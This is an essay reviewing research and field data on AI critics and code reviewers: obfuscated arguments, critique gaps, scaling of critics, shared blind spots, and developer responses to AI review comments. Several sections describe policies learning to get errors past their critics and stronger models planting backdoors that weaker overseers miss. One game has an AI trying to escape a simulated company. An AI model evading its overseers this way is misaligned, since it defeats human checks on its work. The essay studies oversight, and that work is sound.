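In 2020, after experiments in which people debated each other, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which at least one step must be wrong, but nobody can show which one.

Suppose a model argues that a 600-digit number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. At least one of the million claims must then be false, but to identify a false one, a critic would have to find a range that contains a factor, which can be far harder than running the test.

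Small doubts can add up to the same effect. If each of an argument's 1,000 steps is 99.5% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole argument has a 0.7% chance of being right. It contains five errors on average, but an objection to any particular step has only a 0.5% chance of being correct.

If a critic flags an argument as wrong without locating the error, a rater can't tell whether the critic is right, because a mistaken critic could flag a sound argument in the same way. Raters who reject every long argument that the critic flags will reject some correct ones. But if they accept every argument in which the critic can't locate an error, training will reward the policy for arguments that are too long and complicated to refute. This could happen even if the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone. Rewards based on located errors don't help either, because the critic has no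 step to mark.

Critics often detect errors that they can't locate, as in the physics tests by Yeadon and colleagues. But the researchers could identify a false step in those solutions, so a better critic could have found it too. We therefore can't infer from those failures how often models write arguments that are obfuscated in the strict sense.

### Larger models and their own summaries

To test directly whether critics keep up with stronger models, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability to write and critique summaries. Because the models had different pretraining data, the researchers compared them by how well they predicted the human-written training examples instead of by size.

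Each model criticized its own summaries. This could work if recognizing a mistake is easier than avoiding it, but a model that understood its mistakes might have avoided them in the first place. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. Raters found no fault in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models, compared with more than 30% of those from the strongest. Even when raters did find a fault in a summary, critics had more difficulty if it came from a stronger model.

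But the models' ability to criticize improved faster. The larger the model, the more often it wrote a helpful critique of its own faulty summaries. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while smaller ones improved little or not at all. However, revising with a well-chosen critique worked only about as well as writing eight new summaries and picking the best, which took roughly the same amount of computation.

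In these results, raters decided which summaries had faults and which critiques were helpful, so a flaw that both the raters and the critic missed would not be counted. If stronger models make more errors of this kind, the results would make critics look better than they are. The raters did miss many flaws on their own, since they found fault with the model's summaries far more often when they had a critic's help.

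The trend was similar but less consistent on the artificial tasks, where a program could supply the right answers. Saunders and colleagues therefore saw no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold if developers used reinforcement learning to train both the policy and the critic, as developers have since done.

### Knowing about a flaw and stating it

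A critic is useful only if it states the flaws it can detect. To measure whether it does, Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model writes answers (generation), estimates whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination), and states the flaw (critique). They call the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

The abilities are hard to compare because they produce different things. The researchers therefore measured how well each one helps to choose between two answers:

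1. The model writes two answers to the same question. The average quality of such answers is the generator's score, *G*.
2. The discriminator picks the answer that it considers less likely to be flawed. The average quality of its picks is *D*.
3. The critic criticizes both answers, and people judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The answer with the less severe valid critique wins. The average quality of the winners is *C*.

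The gap *D* − *G* measures how well the model can tell when its answers are poor, and *C* − *G* measures how much its critiques help. The most important gap for critics is *D* − *C*. If it is positive, the model can recognize flaws that it doesn't state in a form people accept.

For example, suppose people compare the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same two. Half the time these are the same answer, which is a tie and counts as half a win. A perfect chooser has a win rate of 75%, and a random one 50%. If the discriminator picks the better answer 70% of the time, *D* is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%. If the critic picks it 60% of the time, *C* is 55%, a gap of 5 points.

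On summaries, *D* − *C* was positive and about the same for small and large models. Critics improved with scale but did not close the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. Among the artificial tasks, the gap was positive for the logical formulas but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension, where choosing by critiques worked better than choosing by the discriminator. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading comprehension.

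The comparison favors the discriminator in one way and the critic in another. The discriminator might recognize a writer's style and predict flaws because that writer's answers tend to have them, without detecting any particular flaw. This would inflate *D* on summaries. The critic benefits because people check its critiques and ignore invalid objections, so it can raise objections that might be wrong. The researchers expected the critic's advantage to be small for large models.

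A discriminator also doesn't catch every flaw a model can recognize, since CriticGPT's developers found that critics could point out bugs that a discriminator missed. A gap of zero would therefore not prove that a critic points out every flaw the model could recognize. Saunders and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole approach is limited to what a model can put into words.

### What training adds

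McAleese and colleagues measured how a critic's performance depends on model size. They trained critics from models whose pretraining used from about a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4's to the same amount. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compared these critics, without search, with versions of ChatGPT of the same sizes prompted to write critiques.

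Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and at each size the trained critics missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT. The researchers extended ChatGPT's trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pretraining computation to miss as few bugs as the trained critic.

The researchers call this extrapolation naive. It extends the trend well beyond the largest model they tested, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which resembled the critic's training data. The factor would probably be smaller for natural errors, where the critic had less of an advantage over ChatGPT.

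The experiment also kept the code fixed while the critics grew, so it shows that larger critics find more of the same errors, but not whether they can keep up with the errors of larger policies. The most encouraging result on that question is that the training helped at every size. A developer who builds both the policy and the critic from a new model can expect special training to improve the critic again.

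### What thinking time adds

Reasoning models can also improve by spending more tokens on a task, so a small reviewer with a large thinking budget might keep up with a stronger policy. Trębacz and colleagues studied this with OpenAI's code reviewer. They collected issues that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with different thinking budgets.

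The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used to write the code. Giving the reviewer more tokens mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms. This fits the argument that finding an error takes less work than avoiding it. A model may have to explore many possibilities to write a correct change, but it may need only one good suspicion and a test to show that a change is wrong.

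The advantage was smaller on code written by a model. The reviewer consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Codex may have already avoided the errors it notices easily, leaving ones that take its reviewer longer to find. The two kinds of code may also have contained different kinds of issues.

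The researchers' choice of issues probably makes recall look too high. Every issue was one that an earlier reviewer could find and a person could confirm, so the test leaves out errors that reviewers of this kind tend to miss. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a reviewer also gets no credit for any new issue it finds with its extra time.

The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues expect both to improve in parallel, but they watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments on human-written and Codex-written code lead to changes. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

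### Weaker reviewers against stronger opponents

So far, the critic has been at least about as capable as the policy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. They had language models play four games and estimated how often the overseer would succeed if its opponent were 400 points stronger on Chatbot Arena, which scores models on the Elo scale by which answers people prefer. A 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

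| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognize a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins in the other games.

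Backdoor Code is the closest to a critic's task. The stronger model takes a solution to a programming contest problem and adds a backdoor, a hidden function that makes the program give a wrong output on an input the model has chosen. The changed program must still pass its original tests. The overseer reads the code without its comments and decides whether it is suspicious, but doesn't have to say where the backdoor is.

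As the models became more capable, they improved much faster at winning with backdoors than at detecting them. But the more capable attackers won more often only because their backdoors worked more often. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10% presumably comes from extending the trends to stronger models than the ones Engels and colleagues tested.

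The estimates also assume that developers can oversee a strong model in several stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. This resembles recursive reward modeling. Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Using more stages makes each one easier but adds more opportunities to fail.

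Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for both sides. If the opponent is 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage and succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer at each of the two stages has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, which gives 58% overall. With three intermediate models, the success rate rises to 85% at each of the four stages but is only 52% overall. One intermediate model is best in this example.

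This calculation treats the stages as independent, but if an opponent deceives its overseer in the first stage, the developer may use it as the trusted overseer in the second. The models were also prompted to play hostile roles, and a model trained to deceive may behave differently. The estimates are probably too pessimistic for critics of ordinary errors, because a policy doesn't usually hide its mistakes on purpose. They would become more relevant if a policy learned during training to write errors that its critic misses.

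### Mistakes that models share

A critic doesn't have to be stronger than the policy if it makes different mistakes. Two equally knowledgeable people can correct each other when each knows things the other doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models.

Simply counting how often two models are both right or both wrong would be misleading, because accurate models agree often by chance. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

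*k* = (*o* − *x*) / (1 − *x*),

where *o* is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *x* is the share one would expect by chance. If their errors are unrelated, *k* is 0. If they fail on exactly the same questions, *k* is 1. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

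The definition of *k* has a useful consequence for critics. If two models are equally accurate and each is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*e*.

When *k* is 0, better models share a smaller fraction of their errors. If both models have an error rate of 20%, the second repeats 20% of the first one's errors, and if both have an error rate of 5%, it repeats only 5%. When *k* is 0.5, the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors at the higher error rate and 52.5% at the lower one. Improving both models then hardly increases the share of errors that one could correct in the other, and even nearly perfect models would share about half of their remaining errors.

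Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's errors were to those of models from other developers in the same group. The errors of more capable models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. If the trend continues, it will be harder to find a capable critic that doesn't share the blind spots of the model it checks, even from another company.

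In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge, and gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. One judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A critic with this preference would miss errors made by models similar to itself.

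A policy can still learn from a supervisor that makes some mistakes. Goel and colleagues also trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained on the task. Averaged over 15 tasks, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, and training on their labels raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's.

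All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. It also comes from questions with short answers, and a critic that would answer a question wrongly might still notice the mistake in someone else's reasoning. But Wu and colleagues found that small models often failed to recognize the errors of a twin, which suggests that shared blind spots can affect error-finding as well.

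### Work that is hard to check

In most of these tests, someone could establish the right answer. Critics would be most valuable where this is difficult, such as in deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make such judgments about AI safety research. Models choose the better of two proposals rather than locate errors, so the results apply only indirectly to critics. Still, a model that can't tell a strong proposal from a weak one probably can't reliably say what is wrong with the weak one.

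Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were real differences of opinion about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Discussing the proposals and keeping only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in raised their estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the judgments on these pairs 77% of the time.

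The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most models were close to the 50% expected by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other tasks.

With so few pairs, the scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models or detect small gains. It also measures agreement with researchers, who don't know which proposals would have succeeded, so a model could lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

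The models' failures may also have a fairly specific cause. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it was apparently right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much in these cases on how well a proposal answers the question. If so, better instructions might help more than a stronger model.

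Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the results to design the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the exact factor is uncertain. The models that led this test were not the ones that scored near chance on *TASTE*, but the main difference is probably that models get no feedback on *TASTE* when they prefer a poor proposal.

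Developers can work around this by giving automated researchers work that a test can score. Anthropic describes agents that try to correct one alignment failure at a time in another model and measure their progress on safety benchmarks. The company contrasts this with work that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues argued in 2026 that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors in such work pass undetected. A critic could help with hard-to-supervise work, but there is the least evidence that critics are effective there.

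### Longer outputs

Most of the evidence that critics improve with scale comes from short outputs. The summaries in Saunders and colleagues' study were at most a paragraph long, and CriticGPT reviewed only short programs. By contrast, a single run in Sherburn's test can last 120 hours and produce a long series of experiments, each depending on earlier conclusions. Trębacz and colleagues report that coding agents already produce more code than people can review thoroughly.

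Critics should save raters more time on long outputs than on short ones, at least when the error is in one place. A person looking for a bug in 10,000 lines of code may have to read all of them, but a person checking a comment about one line may need to read only the surrounding function. This advantage disappears when an error comes from the interaction of many distant parts, because the rater has to understand all of them to check the comment. McAleese and colleagues did not study such errors. In the games by Engels and colleagues, each backdoor was in a single program, whereas real attacks can involve several files.

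A longer output also gives a critic more chances to miss an error. The table shows the probability that a critic finds every error, assuming it finds each one independently.

| Errors in the output | Recall of 80% | Recall of 95% | Recall of 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 50 | less than 0.01% | 8% | 61% |

If a model writes ten times as much text with the same number of errors per page, the share of errors a critic misses has to fall to about a tenth of what it was to keep the total number missed the same. Stronger models make fewer errors per page, which reduces the problem, but their remaining errors are harder to find.

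Training tolerates missed errors better. If a critic finds 40 of the 50 errors in a long output, the policy still gets 40 penalties in the right places, and the critic may catch the other kinds of error in later outputs. A kind of error that the critic always misses is a greater danger, because the policy would not learn to avoid it however many outputs the critic checked. Such errors are more likely when the critic and the policy come from the same or similar models.

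## What critics show in everyday use

Programmers are the most likely to encounter an error-finding critic in their daily work. To propose a change to a project, they usually open a pull request, which lets others review the change before it becomes part of the code. An AI reviewer can comment within minutes, and the programmer can then change the code, argue or do nothing. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, records the comments and what follows, so researchers can count how people respond to them on real work. Judging from these records whether the comments were right is much harder.

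### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained their reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two models behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most earlier AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. That is fast, but such a reviewer can't detect, for example, that a function in another file depends on the old behavior. OpenAI's reviewer can search the other files and run code, such as calling a function on an empty list to check whether it fails. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved the results further.

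Programmers stop using a noisy tool, so the researchers accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision. Users can still adjust the balance through instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible.

Experienced software engineers rated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They judged fewer of the trained model's comments to be incorrect or unimportant. But Trębacz said in a talk that even these engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Comments on code from Trębacz's own old project could be hard to judge too. Several times, Trębacz first thought a comment was wrong and needed an hour of close study to see that the reviewer was right.

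### Why OpenAI keeps the training check separate

OpenAI also uses automatic checks to reward models that are learning to write code, but it doesn't use the same reviewer for this. The two uses differ in their tolerance for false alarms and in the information available. A training check can receive extra details about the task, such as a requirement that a function reject negative numbers. In a real project, the reviewer may have to infer whether someone intended the function to accept them.

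Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single model used both to review code for programmers and to check it during training could fail at both jobs. A reviewer cautious enough for programmers would leave more errors unpenalized in training. The policy could also learn to get errors past the check, and the same check would probably miss those errors when reviewing the finished model's code. Separating the two jobs reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model.

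### OpenAI's figures

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.

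The researchers infer from these rates that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. The rates are fairly close, but the gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, that the problems it finds there are less serious, or that people care less about code they didn't write. The researchers don't report how many comments the percentages are based on, how they determined that a comment had led to a change, or how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests. Without that last figure, we can't tell whether it finds problems more or less often in Codex's code than in human-written code.

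These figures describe models from 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published the same comparison for newer models.

Some later evidence addresses whether AI reviewers are more lenient with code from their own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests up to April 2026 that AI agents had both written and reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product did both. Three of the four products compared made 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on code from other products. This doesn't look like leniency, but the difference came mostly from a few pull requests with many comments, and the code itself may have differed. More comments also may not mean more real errors found.

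### How often developers act on AI comments

Independent researchers have counted responses to AI reviewers in four large studies of public repositories. The earliest, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), examined simple tools that were popular in January 2025. The researchers used one language model to decide whether a comment contained a specific suggestion and another to decide whether later changes had addressed it. This procedure agreed with human judgments about 91% of the time on a sample of 150 comments.

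In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied newer reviewers that can plan a review and use tools. They used 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, dating up to November 2025. When a comment proposed replacement code, they counted the proposal as adopted if the code's author changed the line to something closer to the proposed code than to the original, and the change survived into the finished project.

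The other two studies relied on what developers wrote or clicked. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked a comment thread as resolved.

| Study | AI reviewer | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
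| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Four older tools | Later changes address the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 newer reviewers | The author adopts the proposed code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | A reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | not measured |
| Cynthia and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% | not measured |
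| | Cursor | | 67.2% | not measured |
| | OpenAI's Codex | | 54.8% | not measured |

The results differ so much mainly because the studies measured different things. Clicking a button to resolve a thread takes less effort than adopting someone else's code, and developers can also click it to dismiss a comment. The 54.8% for Codex therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's 46% and 53%, even though the numbers are similar.

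Both studies that included human reviewers found a large gap in the humans' favor. One simple reason, for the older tools, is that many comments gave the author nothing to act on. About 40% of those from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion. The newer AI reviewers do propose specific changes, and very freely. In Zhong and colleagues' data, they proposed code in 57% of the conversations they started, while people did so in 21%. A human reviewer may also be the person who has to approve the pull request, which gives the author a reason to comply whether or not the suggestion is good.

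The adoption rate also leaves out some useful comments. Zhong and colleagues read 383 conversations in which someone had replied to an AI suggestion that the author did not adopt. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of them. But in 24.0% the author had fixed the problem another way, and in another 11.2% someone said it was fixed, although the researchers found no matching change. In more than a third of these cases, the comment may well have pointed to a real problem.

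### Wrong comments and ignored comments

In Lin and colleagues' study, 31,073 CodeRabbit comments received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They dismissed 24% of the 31,073 as false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep loading results forever. The developer replied that loading stops when the server reports that there are no more results.

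Other rejected comments were correct, but developers didn't want them. CodeRabbit advised one developer to add error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that they didn't plan to add any while the project was a prototype. Deliberate compromises of this kind accounted for 23.7% of the rejections, and personal preferences for another 18.3%. Giving the reviewer more information about the project could prevent some of these comments, but developers don't always write down their intentions.

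The rejection rate probably overstates how often developers reject CodeRabbit's comments in general. Developers replied to only about 9% of its 332,693 comments, and those who disagreed had more reason to reply, since someone who agrees can simply fix the code. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 classify a reply as a rejection unless it expressed agreement or called in a colleague, so even a question to CodeRabbit counted as a rejection. But the share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

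A lack of response is just as hard to interpret in Cynthia and colleagues' data. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had a reply. The researchers read 470 of the discussions. In 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved, in 112 the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. An unresolved comment is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

Companies that build their own reviewers report other measures, which are no easier to interpret. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialized reviewers report to a coordinator, which removes duplicates and suspected false alarms. In 30 days the system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes, and engineers used an override to force approval for 0.6% of them. This low rate is weak evidence that engineers accepted the comments, because the system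 approves changes with a single warning and normally blocks only those with critical problems. Engineers could therefore ignore many wrong comments without needing the override. Cloudflare gives no count of wrong comments or missed errors.

### Changing the code without fixing it

A developer can change the line a comment refers to without solving the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that reads a quantity. It should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four revisions:

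1. The author reformats the line, and the site marks the comment as outdated. The function still accepts −3.
2. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through.
3. The author moves the check to another function and corrects it.
4. Someone edits that other function, and zero gets through again.

Counting changed lines would record a success at the first revision, although nothing had improved. Testing only the reviewer's example, −3, would record a success at the second. Neither method would detect that the error returned at the fourth.

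Alenezi tested several ways of tracking such problems on artificial revision histories with 441 review comments. Treating an outdated comment as resolved gave the wrong answer for 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem. Alenezi designed the histories to include partial repairs and returning errors, so the percentage doesn't measure how often this method is wrong in real projects. Sun and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues partly avoided this mistake by comparing the content of the change with the comment.

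A change that does exactly what a review comment asked can still be a mistake, because the comment may be wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested this with two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, which received GitHub Copilot's reviews and had one session to respond. On five pull requests that needed no repair, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. On 24 pull requests that broke a rule, Copilot's review did not significantly change how often the models repaired the violation. Copilot had no instructions about the rules, which makes the second result less surprising. The sample is small, and some of the unneeded edits may have been harmless or even improved the code.

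Still, a high rate of changes is weak evidence that the comments are good when a coding agent makes the changes. This caveat applies to OpenAI's figures because code authors there often use Codex to respond to comments. A better measure would be whether the new version passes a test that the old version failed.

### Noise and missed bugs in the Linux kernel

A dispute among Linux kernel developers shows how a reviewer can look useful or noisy depending on whether its reviews or its individual comments are counted. The reviewer, Sashiko, comments on proposed changes to the kernel. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wants to make it mandatory for work on memory management and cites a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this is the rate per review, so a larger share of the individual comments is wrong. For example, if every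 review had two comments, each independently correct 37% of the time, 60% of reviews would contain at least one correct comment, but 63% of the comments would be false alarms.

Some correct comments are also a burden. Among 204 Sashiko reviews with findings, 19% described problems that were already in the surrounding code. Developers may have felt obliged to fix these bugs even though they hadn't caused them. However, in *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a comment on the news site LWN, pbonzini reports that most of the developers he had spoken to found the rate of false alarms acceptable.

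Researchers can also use the kernel's records to estimate how many bugs a reviewer misses. Developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change that caused it. Researchers can then test a reviewer on that earlier change, as Yang and colleagues did with other projects. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent issues, according to the announcement quoted on social media by irogers, who helped the Sashiko team.

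People had let all of these bugs into the kernel, so finding half of them would be a real help. But the figure comes from the tool's developers, covers only bugs that somebody has since discovered, and leaves out any harm from wrong comments. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, another comment on LWN, points out that a reviewer could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to introduce twice as many.

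### When the reviewer finds nothing

The response rates above don't reflect errors that the reviewer missed. OpenAI's reviewer made no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote. The share of comments leading to changes would be the same whether 2% or 20% of the pull requests it didn't comment on contained a serious bug.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer pull requests needed a bug fix after being merged. This is the right kind of evidence, but they give no numbers, and better code from Codex or better tests could have caused the drop. Trębacz also says in the talk that over-reliance has already begun to appear. The company watches for problems that slip through and had not found this to be a major issue by late 2025.

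Relying on a clean review is most dangerous when nobody else looks closely. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 90.6% of the pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review comment from a person or a program, and for Codex the figure was 98.2%. Some people may have read the code and had no comments, but the records don't distinguish them from people who approved it without reading it.

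Human reviewers may also be paying less attention than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research and development, people now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code than in early 2024. The decline also appeared in pull requests with no sign of AI use, so it may have causes other than trust in AI, but it still gives people fewer chances to notice what an AI reviewer missed.

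### Errors in scientific papers

Researchers have also tried critics on scientific papers, but the best figures so far come from tests rather than everyday use. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. About 15 of every 16 problems it reported did not match a known error, though some of these may have been real.

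More recent systems have done much better on a different test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a researcher who used all the systems together might have to read many wrong objections to find those 93 errors. The inserted errors may also have been easier to find than the published ones, which their authors and reviewers had missed.
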